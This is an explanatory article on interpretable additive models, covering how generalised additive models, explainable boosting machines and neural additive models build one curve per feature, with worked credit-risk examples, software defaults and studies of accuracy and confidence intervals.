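# Neural additive models and explainable boosting machines: accuracy and readability of models built from one curve per feature

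## Additive models and shape functions

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input feature. It works on tabular data, where each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as income or age. For each feature, the model learns a curve, called a shape function, that turns the feature's value into its contribution. A person can therefore draw the whole model as a set of graphs. Statisticians developed GAMs in the 1980s. Two newer versions come from machine learning. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build the curves from many small decision trees, and neural additive models (NAMs) use one small neural network per feature. Both are meant for fields such as lending and medicine, where people want accurate predictions and need to check how a model arrives at them.

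### From straight lines to curves

The simplest additive model is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. Each feature's effect is a straight line, so if one more year of age adds two units to the prediction at 25, it also adds two units at 75. Logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up straight lines in the same way, but a fixed formula then converts the sum into a probability.

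Many real effects are not linear. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used an additive model to study the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The risk of death was low and flat from age 18 to 50, rose slowly until about 66, climbed steeply to about 90 and then levelled off. A single straight line would be wrong for most age groups. An old remedy is to cut the feature into bands and give each band its own weight, but somebody has to choose the bands. Banded logistic scorecards of this kind still dominate much of regulated lending, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026).

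The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each straight line with a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data:

g(E[y]) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Here x1 to xK are the K features, f1 to fK are their shape functions, β is a constant, and E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with those feature values. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For a quantity such as a house price, g can leave the value unchanged. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line.

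### Log-odds and centring

When the model predicts a probability p, the usual link function is the logarithm of p/(1−p), known as the log-odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, and 90% has about +2.2. The model converts a score back to a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

Hastie and Tibshirani had two reasons for working on the log-odds scale. First, a sum of curves can be any number, and so can log-odds, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Second, the overall frequency of the outcome affects only the constant, β. If the odds of default double for every kind of borrower, β goes up and the curves don't change.

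The data cannot determine how high any single curve should sit, because raising the age curve by 1 everywhere and lowering the income curve by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Hastie and Tibshirani dealt with this by requiring each curve to average zero, and later GAMs do the same. The software subtracts from each curve its mean over the training data and adjusts the constant to compensate. A contribution above zero then raises the score compared with the average for that feature, and one below zero lowers it. Caruana and colleagues point out that centering also lets an analyst delete one curve without raising or lowering the predictions overall. For probabilities this is only approximately true, since the conversion from scores is not linear. The average is taken over the people in the training data, so a lender with riskier customers would have a different zero line.

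### One loan applicant

A hypothetical lender's model predicts default from three features. The constant, or baseline score, is −2.0, which corresponds to a default risk of 11.9%. For an applicant who uses credit cards heavily, has a short credit history and has never missed a payment, the three curves give +0.9, +0.4 and −0.6. The total score is −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −1.3, which corresponds to a risk of 21.4%.

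*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives the same kind of account of the credit scores its model predicted for two real applicants in a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. A long credit history raised one applicant's score, while frequent use of credit and heavy instalment debt lowered the other's.

On the log-odds scale, heavy card use is worth +0.9 to everyone who has that level of it. In percentage points it is worth different amounts to different people:

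| Score before card use | Risk before card use | Risk after adding +0.9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 1.8% | 4.3% | 2.5 points |
| −2.2 (the applicant above) | 10.0% | 21.4% | 11.4 points |
| −0.4 | 40.1% | 62.2% | 22.1 points |

A contribution of +0.9 multiplies the odds by about 2.5 in every row. A given contribution changes the probability most when the applicant is near 50% and hardly at all when the outcome is already close to certain.

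The number of percentage points that card use adds therefore also depends on the order in which the lender adds the features, even for one person. If the lender adds card use first, to the baseline, the risk rises about 13 points, from 11.9% to 25.0%. If the lender adds it last, the risk rises 11.4 points. The change in log-odds is +0.9 in either order, which is why GAM graphs for probabilities normally have log-odds on the vertical axis, even though most people find percentages easier to think about.

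### How statisticians fitted the first GAMs

Hastie and Tibshirani's main reason for adding up curves was a shortage of data, rather than readability. A natural way to estimate an applicant's risk is to average the outcomes of similar applicants, who are plentiful when there is only one feature but scarce when there are ten. If the data are spread evenly across ten features, a box that holds a tenth of all applicants has to cover about 79% of the range of every feature, so the people inside it are hardly similar. Estimating one curve per feature avoids this problem because applicants need to be similar on only one feature at a time. However, it can introduce a different kind of error if the true pattern is not a sum of curves.

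They used a method called backfitting, which they credited to Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle, who had described it in 1981. It starts with the constant set to the average outcome and every curve flat at zero. It then takes one feature and, for each case, subtracts the constant and the other curves' values from the outcome. If the outcome is 52 and the rest of the model predicts 40, the remainder is 12. The algorithm fits a smooth curve to these remainders, plotted against the feature, and that curve becomes the feature's new shape function. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through the features until the total error stops falling.

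Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra step, because an outcome of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and so leaves no usable remainder. Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure, local scoring, replaces each outcome y with a stand-in equal to the current score plus (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the current predicted probability. For example, a borrower who defaults despite a predicted risk of 20% has a current score of −1.4 and gets a stand-in of about 3.6. Backfitting then runs on the stand-ins, weighting each case by p(1 − p), and the procedure repeats with updated probabilities.

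They tried this on 306 women and men who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970, predicting five-year survival from age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. Straight lines accounted for 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit, and curves for 13%. Other statisticians had already built a formula for these data by hand, with a cubic term for age and a logarithm for the nodes. It accounted for 15%, and its curves looked very similar to those local scoring found automatically.

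Any smoothing method can do the curve-drawing inside backfitting. The 1986 paper used short straight lines fitted to neighbouring points and mentioned cubic splines as an alternative, and splines later became the usual choice. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials joined so that the joins do not show. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, proved that backfitting always converges for a class of smoothers that includes them. The smoothing spline for a feature is the curve f that minimises

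Σ (y − f(x))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first part measures how far the curve is from the data. The second measures how much it bends, and λ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. With λ at zero the curve runs through every point (provided no two cases share the same x), and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) notes that current software usually skips backfitting and estimates all the splines together by maximising a likelihood with a similar penalty on bending.

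### Where smooth curves go wrong

The penalty on bending is a problem when the true effect has a step. A step bends very sharply at one point, so a spline spreads it into a slope and gets the values on both sides wrong. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, point out that such steps are common. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and people who decide on loans, school places or medical treatment often use cut-offs.

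Hospital data provide good evidence for steps of this kind. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that the risk of death among pneumonia patients rises abruptly once systolic blood pressure drops below 80 mmHg. They also found a jump in risk at age 80 in three intensive-care datasets together spanning three decades. Bodies do not change suddenly at round numbers, so it is more likely that doctors treat patients differently on either side of them. The team used curves built from trees, which can represent a jump directly.

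Splines usually lose a modest amount of accuracy by being smooth. Lou and colleagues compared spline GAMs with tree-based ones. On a dataset of spam emails, the splines misclassified 6.4% of messages and the best tree-based method 4.8%. On the strength of concrete, the typical error was 5.67 with splines, 4.89 with trees and 10.43 with linear regression. Across all the datasets, the average gain from trees was about 5%, though splines were slightly ahead on one dataset about music. An advantage of smoothness is that spline curves change very little from one sample of data to the next. A tree-based curve that is too flexible will show jumps that are only noise. Caruana and colleagues said that a rise in pneumonia risk at age 86 in one of their own curves might be an artefact of the model.

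### A readable model and an explanation of an unreadable one

Deep neural networks and large ensembles of deep decision trees are called black-box models because their full computation is too complex for anyone to read. A common response is to compute a simplified account of the model's behaviour after training, called a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known method, explains a single prediction by running the black box on many slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a small linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights are informative about the black box only to the extent that the linear model approximates it well near that input. Agarwal and colleagues object that such explanations are often unfaithful to the original computation and rarely give a view of the whole model.

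The computer evaluates a GAM's curves directly, so no imitation of the model is needed to explain it. Anyone with the lender's three graphs, a ruler and a calculator could reproduce the 21.4%, or calculate the prediction for a future applicant. Agarwal and colleagues call the graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) call this property "glass-box", meaning that the prediction function is visible over the entire range of inputs.

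### What the restriction costs and what it buys

Each curve in a plain GAM depends on only one feature, so the model cannot represent a case where heavy card use is dangerous only for people on low incomes. Whether this restriction is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces accuracy and how much a person can really learn from the curves.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had scores of −1.3 and −2.5, and three who repaid had −1.8, −2.2 and −3.0. The first defaulter outscores all three repayers and the second outscores one, so the defaulter scores higher in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 4/6, or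 0.67. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, adding 1 to every score would raise all the predicted risks but leave the AUROC unchanged. A good AUROC therefore does not guarantee sensible probabilities. Differences between methods can look tiny on this scale. For example, when Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous measurements in their pneumonia model with bands chosen by medical experts, the AUROC fell by about 0.01.

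The accuracy lost by using an additive model varies widely between datasets. In the comparison by Lou and colleagues, the best GAM had a slightly lower error rate than a random forest (a black-box ensemble of trees) on a census dataset, 14.6% against 14.9%. On the task of telling the letters A to M from N to Z, the GAM's error rate was 17.2% and the random forest's was 6.2%.

Readability is harder to measure. Even an exact record of a model's arithmetic can be too long to take in. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, for hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms, and they presented it by showing the six that mattered most for each of three patients. They also warn against reading the curves as causes, because adding or removing a feature and retraining will change the curves of correlated features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contour plots some GAMs add for pairs of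 features are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject.

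## How explainable boosting machines learn the curves

An explainable boosting machine builds each shape function from thousands of very small decision trees, each using only one feature. It uses gradient boosting, in which the model starts out crude and every new tree corrects a little of the remaining error. Lou and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2012. Like backfitting, it cycles through the features, but at each visit it adds a correction to the feature's existing curve instead of replacing the curve. The correction can be crude, whereas a replacement has to capture the whole shape at once.

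Lou and colleagues got their best results from trees with only two to four leaves. A tree with two leaves makes a single cut, such as "income below 30,000", and assigns one number to each side. A year later, *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) added terms for selected pairs of features. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the open-source software that introduced the name "explainable boosting machine" and that most EBM users use today.

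### Bins and small trees

Before training, the software sorts each feature's values into bins. Each feature can have up to 1,024 bins, according to InterpretML's reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the version that predicts quantities. The default cut points are quantiles, so each bin holds roughly the same number of cases. With 50,000 loans and 1,024 bins, each bin would hold about 49 loans. Missing values get their own bin, and an analyst can set the cut points by hand.

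Binning greatly reduces the work of finding the best cut. The algorithm adds up the errors in each bin and compares at most 1,023 possible cuts, however many cases there are. However, the model treats two incomes in the same bin as identical. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, calculate that the error this causes is small if the true curve has no jumps. The largest such error roughly halves when the number of bins doubles.

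Suppose a feature has three bins with equal numbers of cases. On average, the outcomes are 2 below the model's current predictions in the first bin, equal to them in the second, and 2 above them in the third. A tree with three leaves can fit the errors −2, 0 and +2 exactly. The algorithm multiplies them by a small fraction called the learning rate, here 0.1, and adds −0.2, 0 and +0.2 to the curve. The remaining errors are −1.8, 0 and +1.8, so the next visit to this feature adds −0.18, 0 and +0.18. If nothing else changes, 0.9ⁿ of the original error remains after n visits, so 22 visits recover 90% of the effect.

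A tree with two leaves cannot fit three different numbers, but a series of such trees can. The first tree might separate the first bin from the other two and add −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. The errors are then −1.8, −0.1 and +1.9, so the best cut separates the third bin. The second tree makes that cut and adds −0.095, −0.095 and +0.19. The curve after two trees is −0.295, +0.005 and +0.29, which is close to the right shape. Recovering 90% of the effect this way takes about 30 trees instead of 22.

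For yes-or-no outcomes, the tree fits a gradient of the loss instead of a plain error, as *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) explains. With the usual loss, the tree fits y − p, the outcome minus the predicted probability. The software has used a refinement called LogitBoost since February 2024, according to InterpretML's *Releases*. LogitBoost divides the sum of y − p in a leaf by the sum of p(1 − p), which converts the error into log-odds. Suppose ten borrowers in a leaf each have a predicted risk of 20%, and three of them default. The predicted number of defaults is two, so the sum of the errors is 1, the divisor is 1.6, and the leaf's value is 0.625. With a learning rate of 0.015, the curve rises by about 0.009 in the bins that the leaf covers.

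### Why the steps are so small

If two features carry the same information and the algorithm takes full-sized steps, the order in which it visits them determines their curves. Suppose a table contains both monthly and annual income. With a learning rate of 1, the curve for whichever feature comes first captures the entire effect of income. The other curve stays flat because there is no error left for it to correct.

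With a learning rate of 0.1, the first feature picks up 10% of the effect, the second picks up 10% of what is left, and so on, until the first has 52.6% and the second 47.4%. At 0.015 the split is 50.4% to 49.6%, so it hardly matters which came first. The documentation for Cyclic Boosting, a related method, suggests a learning rate for users who don't want the order of features to matter. Since August 2024 the EBM software has also shuffled the starting order in each copy of the model, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*.

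Small steps also help when only one of two correlated features has a real effect. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.8, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome equals B. If the algorithm visits A first and takes a full step, A's curve becomes a line with a slope of 0.8, and B's gets a slope of only 0.36. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slopes after the first round are 0.08 for A and 0.094 for B, so B is ahead even though it came second. However, A's slope keeps rising until about round 13, when it reaches 0.36, and only then falls back towards zero. If training stops early, some of B's effect stays on A's curve.

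### The difference from ordinary gradient boosting

Ordinary gradient boosting lets a tree cut on several features. A tree in XGBoost, the best-known package, might first divide borrowers by card use and then divide the heavy users by income. One of its leaves would then hold a value that applies only to heavy users with low incomes, so that value can't be assigned to either feature's curve. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) point out in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that this makes it hard to judge what any single feature contributes. In an EBM, every tree for a single-feature curve cuts on that feature alone.

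Ordinary boosting with one cut per tree also produces a sum of curves, but each new tree uses whichever feature reduces the error most. The original EBM algorithm instead cycles through all the features and gives each the same number of trees.

The current software is closer to ordinary boosting in this respect than most descriptions of EBMs suggest. In *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub, a package maintainer explained that pure rotation overfitted some features and underfitted others. Rotation gives a feature with a simple effect as many trees as one with a complicated effect, and the simpler feature's later trees may fit only noise. The maintainer thought this caused some of the jaggedness in EBM graphs.

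Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, the software has by default mixed rotation through the features with "greedy" steps. It records how much each feature's latest tree could reduce the error and takes the next step on the feature with the largest figure. These figures go out of date as the model changes, so the algorithm occasionally sweeps through all the features to refresh them. With 20 features and the current settings, it takes 200 greedy steps for every sweep of 20. InterpretML's guide to the settings, *Hyperparameters*, also lists a default under which the sweeps refresh the figures without adding to the curves. InterpretML's overview, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, therefore describes the original round-robin algorithm, not the current default.

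Under the new scheme, small steps should still divide credit among correlated features. After a few steps on annual income, its recorded gain drops below that of monthly income, and the algorithm switches to monthly income. But the scheme no longer guarantees each feature an equal number of turns.

### Averaging the copies and collapsing the trees

The software trains 14 copies of the model, known as outer bags. For each copy, it sets aside a different random 15% of the data and trains on the rest. After each round it checks the error on those cases, and it stops when 100 rounds have brought no improvement. The final curve for each feature is the average of the 14 curves. Since these curves jump in slightly different places and contain different noise, their average is smoother than any one of them. InterpretML's developers suggest letting each copy overfit slightly, because averaging removes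 much of the resulting noise.

In 2012, Lou and colleagues averaged 100 trees within each step, each fitted to resampled data. The current software still offers this option but leaves it off by default, because fitting 20 trees per step makes training about 20 times slower.

The finished model is small, however many trees were used to build it. All the trees for one feature cut only at the edges of its bins, so their sum has one value per bin. In the example with three bins, the software can store the curve's three values and delete the trees without changing any prediction. A model with ten features and no pairwise terms therefore consists of a constant and ten lookup tables, each with about 1,000 entries or fewer. To make a prediction, the computer finds the right bin in each table and adds the entries to the constant.

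### Settings that differ and change

The same analysis can produce different curves in different versions of the software. Jenkins, Nori and colleagues (2026), in *Package {interpret}*, document a version for the statistical language R whose defaults are quite unlike those of the main Python package. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two compare as follows:

| Setting | Python | R |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum bins per feature | 1,024 | 255 |
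| Maximum leaves per tree | 2 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Outer bags | 14 | 16 |
| Rounds without improvement before stopping | 100 | 50 |
| Maximum rounds | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The developers choose these values mostly by trial and error and sometimes revise them. In 2024 the maintainer wrote on GitHub that three leaves worked best on most datasets and that two was "pretty bad actually". In March 2025 two leaves became the default for yes-or-no outcomes. The current guide recommends two for smooth effects and three for data with many sharp transitions. The developers also warn that the changes made in February 2024 can alter the shape of the curves, so anyone reproducing a published EBM graph needs to know which version and settings produced it.

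### What the error bars measure

EBM graphs usually show a band around each curve. Its width comes from the standard deviation of the 14 copies' values in each bin. A wide band means the curve's height depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the training data.

The band is likely to be too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. A confidence interval should reflect how much the curve would change with an entirely new sample of people, but the 14 copies all draw on the same sample, and any two of them share most of their cases. For a plain average, the spread between random 85% portions of a dataset is only about 42% of the true standard error. The figure will differ for an EBM curve, which is more complicated than an average, but the problem is the same. The spread also does not capture errors that all the copies share, such as a curve that is too flat because training stopped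 early.

A more thorough approach, the bootstrap, draws many new datasets from the original one, with some cases repeated and others left out, and trains a full model on each. This takes a long time, and Fang and colleagues found it works badly. They generated 1,000 cases from known curves and retrained an EBM 250 times. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% of the time with five features, and 51% with twenty.

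### Confidence intervals from a different update rule

Fang and colleagues obtain better intervals by changing the boosting procedure itself. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the curve, and statisticians have no general theory for where that process ends up. The new method replaces the sum with a running average, an idea that Zhou and Hooker introduced in 2019 as Boulevard regularisation. If f is the curve, t the new tree, b the number of the round and λ the learning rate, the two rules are:

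ordinary boosting: f_new = f_old + λt

running average: f_new = ((b − 1)/b) f_old + (λ/b) t

Under the second rule, the curve always equals λ times the average of all the trees so far. Each new tree therefore has less effect than the one before, and the curve converges instead of continuing to fit noise, so there is no need to choose when to stop adding trees.

However, the curve settles too low. Suppose the true effect in some bin is 2, the curve's value there is f, and λ is 1. Each tree fits the remaining error, 2 − f, and the curve is the average of the trees, so it settles where f = 2 − f, which gives 1, half the true effect. In general, the curve shrinks to λ/(1 + λ) of its true height. One version of the method corrects this by multiplying the curve by (1 + λ)/λ at the end. Another avoids the shrinkage by leaving out a feature's own curve when it calculates the errors for that feature,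 much as backfitting does.

This gives the final curve a known formula, a type of kernel ridge regression. The curve's height at any point is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. A 95% interval is that height plus or minus 1.96 × σ × ‖r‖, where σ is the typical size of the noise in the outcomes and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The software can do this calculation on bins instead of individual cases, so the time per interval doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

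The theory depends on several assumptions, and some are hard to satisfy:

- The true pattern is a sum of single-feature curves, and none of the curves has a jump. The sudden changes in risk that Lengerich and colleagues found in hospital data would break this condition.
- The noise is independent and equally large for every case. The theory covers numerical outcomes, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default to later work.
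- The positions of the cuts do not depend on the outcomes that determine the leaf values, and after an initial period the trees' structures come from a fixed distribution. Ordinary EBM trees choose their cuts by looking at the errors. The team reports that the method tends to work well anyway.
- The features do not overlap too much. The version with rescaling needs them to be close to unrelated if it is to run at full speed, which the team calls "admittedly strong". The version that leaves out a feature's own curve only needs to rule out features that are nearly interchangeable.

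In the simulations, the second version's intervals had almost exactly the right coverage:

| Features | Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Typical error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrapped EBM | 29% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 26 s |
| 5 | Running average | 95% | 2.61 | 0.66 | 3 s |
| 20 | Bootstrapped EBM | 51% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 43 s |
| 20 | Running average | 95% | 3.90 | 1.00 | 12 s |

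The intervals are reliable, but they are five to seven times as wide as the bootstrapped ones. The predictions are also worse, with a typical error 72% higher than the ordinary EBM's when there are twenty features. On real datasets about bankruptcy, heart attacks and crime, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the new one trained roughly 10 to 30 times faster. On a dataset of 50,000 video-game matches, the new method took 29 seconds and the ordinary EBM over an hour, but the new method's error was 0.142, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary EBM. For now, the method looks more useful for finding out which parts of a curve's shape are real than for replacing the standard EBM as a predictor.

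### Steps, sparse bins and the edge of the data

Because every tree is a step function, an EBM curve is a staircase. Many bins and 14 copies can make the steps small, but a smooth effect still comes out slightly jagged. The main remedy is to start training with "smoothing rounds", 75 by default for yes-or-no outcomes and 500 for quantities. In these rounds the trees cut at random places instead of the best ones, as InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* explains. This produces a smooth base, and later rounds add any sharp transitions. In a demonstration with 50,000 artificial cases, the developers used 5,000 smoothing rounds and an additional penalty, and the model recovered a sine curve on one feature and a square wave on another. The developers knew the true shapes in advance, which makes such settings easier to choose.

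Noise is worst where data are scarce. The software allows leaves with as few as four cases. If four borrowers in a leaf each have a predicted risk of 10%, the leaf's value is −1.1 log-odds if none of them defaults and +1.7 if one does. The learning rate shrinks each step, but repeated steps in the same direction add up until the check on held-out cases stops them. Quantile bins don't fully solve this problem. In a dataset of 1,000 people, almost every distinct income gets its own bin. In a much larger dataset, the top bin may hold the richest 0.1% of applicants, and the model gives them all the same contribution even though their incomes can differ tenfold or more. For data with large outliers, the developers suggest holding out more cases or using the median of the copies.

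The curve is flat beyond the range of the training data because the lookup table has no further entries. If the largest loan in the data was 50,000, a loan of 500,000 gets the same contribution as one of 50,000. This is a serious limitation for a bank that wants to test a credit-card portfolio against unemployment higher than any in its records, because a flat curve is likely to understate the danger. A straight line would continue to rise, but that may be just as wrong.

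Training is slow compared with similar methods because each tree contributes so little. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, measured average training times with default settings of 22 seconds on a small heart-disease dataset, 240 seconds on census data about income, and 460 seconds on card fraud. Much of this time may be unnecessary. After an automated search for better settings, training on the census data took 26 seconds and the AUROC was still 0.929, although the search had to train many models. On card fraud, training time fell less, from 460 seconds to 310. Predictions are fast, and the developers made single predictions faster still in version 0.7.7 of the package (2026).

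## How neural additive models learn the curves

A neural additive model replaces the trees of an explainable boosting machine with small neural networks. Each network takes one number, such as an applicant's income, and returns that feature's contribution to the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues released the method in 2020 and published it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021.

William Potts proposed an earlier form of this idea, generalised additive neural networks, in 1999. These typically had one to five hidden units per feature. An analyst looked at plots of the remaining errors, decided whether to add or remove a unit for some feature, and retrained the model. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this took so much work that the networks stayed very small and never became accurate. NAMs use much larger networks and train them without an analyst's intervention.

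### One small network per feature

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and applies a function called an activation. The most common activation, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Agarwal and colleagues used two designs for the subnetworks. One has three layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, with 6,401 adjustable numbers (parameters) per feature. The other has a single layer of 1,024 ExUs, a new type of unit described below.

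The model adds up the subnetworks' outputs, as in any other GAM. All the subnetworks are trained together by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the score is a sum, every subnetwork gets the same error signal for a given case, the predicted probability minus the actual outcome (p − y). If a borrower with a predicted risk of 20% defaults, the signal is −0.8, and training pushes up all of that borrower's contributions. Training on many borrowers separates the effects of the features. If people with missed payments default more often than predicted and people with low incomes don't, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones on the missed-payments curve, while the two cancel out on the income curve.

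Training adjusts all of a NAM's curves at once, so the order of the features doesn't matter, although it can in an EBM. However, a NAM's weights start at random values, so two training runs on the same data can produce different curves.

After training, the software can evaluate each subnetwork across its feature's range and store the results in a lookup table similar to an EBM's. Beyond the range of the training data, an EBM's curve is flat, but a ReLU subnetwork's curve is made of straight segments and continues at the slope of the last one, which might be based on only a few cases.

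### Why ordinary networks smooth over jumps

In theory, a large enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous curve very closely. To test whether training finds such a curve in practice, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether a network could memorise artificial data. They took 100 evenly spaced values of x between −1 and 1 and gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9. For each x they drew 100 yes-or-no labels, each with that probability of being yes, which made 10,000 cases. The probabilities at neighbouring points are unrelated, so the correct curve is extremely jagged.

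ReLU networks could not fit sharp jumps in the data, even after 10,000 training passes. A network with a single layer of 1,024 units and a three-layer network both produced fairly smooth curves.

The slopes required help explain why. Neighbouring points are about 0.02 apart. If the probability is 10% at one point and 90% at the next, the curve has to rise by 4.4 log-odds over that distance, a slope of about 220. A typical ReLU unit with one input starts with a slope of around 1 or 2, and training changes the weights only a little at a time. An ordinary ReLU unit also keeps rising once it has switched on, so an adjustment that helps with one jump alters the curve everywhere to one side of it, and other units have to compensate.

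Agarwal and colleagues mention in a footnote that the failure disappears with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all 10,000 cases at every step instead of a random batch. The networks can therefore represent the jagged curve, and the usual way of training them causes part of the trouble. Trees can fit data like these easily, because an EBM with one bin per point could store 100 separate values.

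### A unit with an exponential slope

The ExU, short for "exp-centred unit", makes steep slopes easier to reach. For an input x it computes

h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

where f is the activation and w and b are the numbers that training adjusts. The unit switches on at x = b, and above that point its slope is e^w. At w = 4 the slope is about 55, so a change of 0.02 in the input moves the output by about 1.1. With w = 0 the slope would be 1, and the same change would move the output by only 0.02.

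Because w is in the exponent, adding 0.1 to it always makes the slope about 10.5% steeper. If each training step can change a parameter by 0.01, raising an ordinary weight from 1 to 55 takes about 5,400 steps in the same direction. Moving w from 0 to 4 has the same effect on the slope and takes 400 steps. ExUs let a network learn steep curves in fewer steps, but they don't add to the curves it can represent.

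An uncapped steep unit would distort the curve to the right of b. With a slope of 55, its output would already be 55 at x = b + 1. Agarwal and colleagues therefore cap the activation at a maximum n, which they set to 1 in their experiments. The output is then 0 up to b, climbs to 1 over a distance of e^(−w), and stays at 1. At w = 4 that distance is only 0.018, so the unit is almost a step. Each unit can only rise, but a negative output weight turns the rise into a fall. A layer of 1,024 such units adds up near-steps of different heights, which is close to what an EBM does with two-leaf trees.

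ExU networks also failed on the toy data when their weights w started at the usual small values. They worked when w started at around 3 to 4, which gives slopes of roughly 20 to 55. With these larger starting weights, the network begins as a random jagged curve, and training has to flatten it wherever the data do not support the jumps.

### Keeping the jaggedness in check

A network that can memorise random probabilities will also fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues expect most real curves to be smooth with a few large jumps, and they use several methods to steer the model towards such curves. Two of these are penalties in the quantity that training minimises:

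prediction error + λ₁ × (average squared contribution) + λ₂ × (size of the weights)

The λ₁ term, the output penalty, keeps a feature's curve near zero unless moving it away from zero improves the fit. It also favours splitting a contribution evenly between features that carry the same information. For example, if monthly and annual income should together contribute 1, assigning it all to one feature adds 1² = 1 to the sum of squares, while splitting it evenly adds only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The λ₂ term, weight decay, discourages large weights.

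Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, so the curve cannot depend on any single steep unit. For age in MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, the networks with units switched off gave very jagged curves, while the full network, which in effect averages them, gave a much smoother one. Feature dropout switches off whole subnetworks. If the annual-income network is sometimes missing, the monthly-income network has to learn the effect too. Later researchers have added penalties that directly target features that can substitute for each other.

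Finally, the team averages an ensemble of networks trained on different random splits of the data. They draw each network's curve as a faint line, so a reader can see where the curves match. The lines usually spread apart where data are scarce. Like the bands around EBM curves, the spread is probably too narrow to serve as a confidence interval.

The evidence for using ExUs is mixed. The team tuned NAMs on five datasets, and the tuned model used ExUs on only two of them, MIMIC-II and a dataset of card fraud. On card fraud, ExUs raised the accuracy score from 0.974 with ordinary units to 0.980 (1 is perfect). On MIMIC-II, both kinds of unit scored about 0.829, although the ExU curves were much jumpier, so a reader can't use accuracy to decide which jumps to believe. At least one jump had a clear cause in the data. The predicted risk dropped where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332, because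 whoever prepared the data had filled in missing measurements with the average, 332.

### What training by gradients makes possible

A NAM is differentiable, meaning that a small change in any weight produces a calculable change in the output. Developers can therefore connect it to other networks and train the whole system together with backpropagation. An ordinary decision tree makes hard cuts, and moving a cut slightly usually changes no predictions, so backpropagation has no gradient to follow.

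A neural additive model can predict several related outcomes at once, which is called multitask learning. Each feature gets several subnetworks, and each task's curve for that feature is a weighted sum of their outputs. The reader still sees only one curve per feature for each task.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial tasks with three features. The first two features had the same curves in every task. The third feature's curve was a sine wave, a cosine wave, their sum, or the negative of one of these. They trained on 2,500 examples, tested on 10,000 and repeated the experiment 20 times. The mean squared error was 1.083 for separate NAMs and 0.712 for the shared one, which did better in 119 of the 120 comparisons. Giving the separate NAMs extra subnetworks sometimes helped slightly, but they still did worse than the shared NAM, so its advantage came from sharing data.

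The 34% difference understates the improvement. The team added random noise to the outcomes, and if the stated figure of 5/6 is the noise's standard deviation, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.69. (If 5/6 were the variance, the lowest possible error would be 0.83, and the shared NAM could not have scored 0.712.) The avoidable error therefore fell from about 0.39 to 0.02. However, the team designed these tasks to favour sharing, since two of the three curves were the same in every task. The gain was very small on real data about reoffending, where the tasks were predictions for men and for women.

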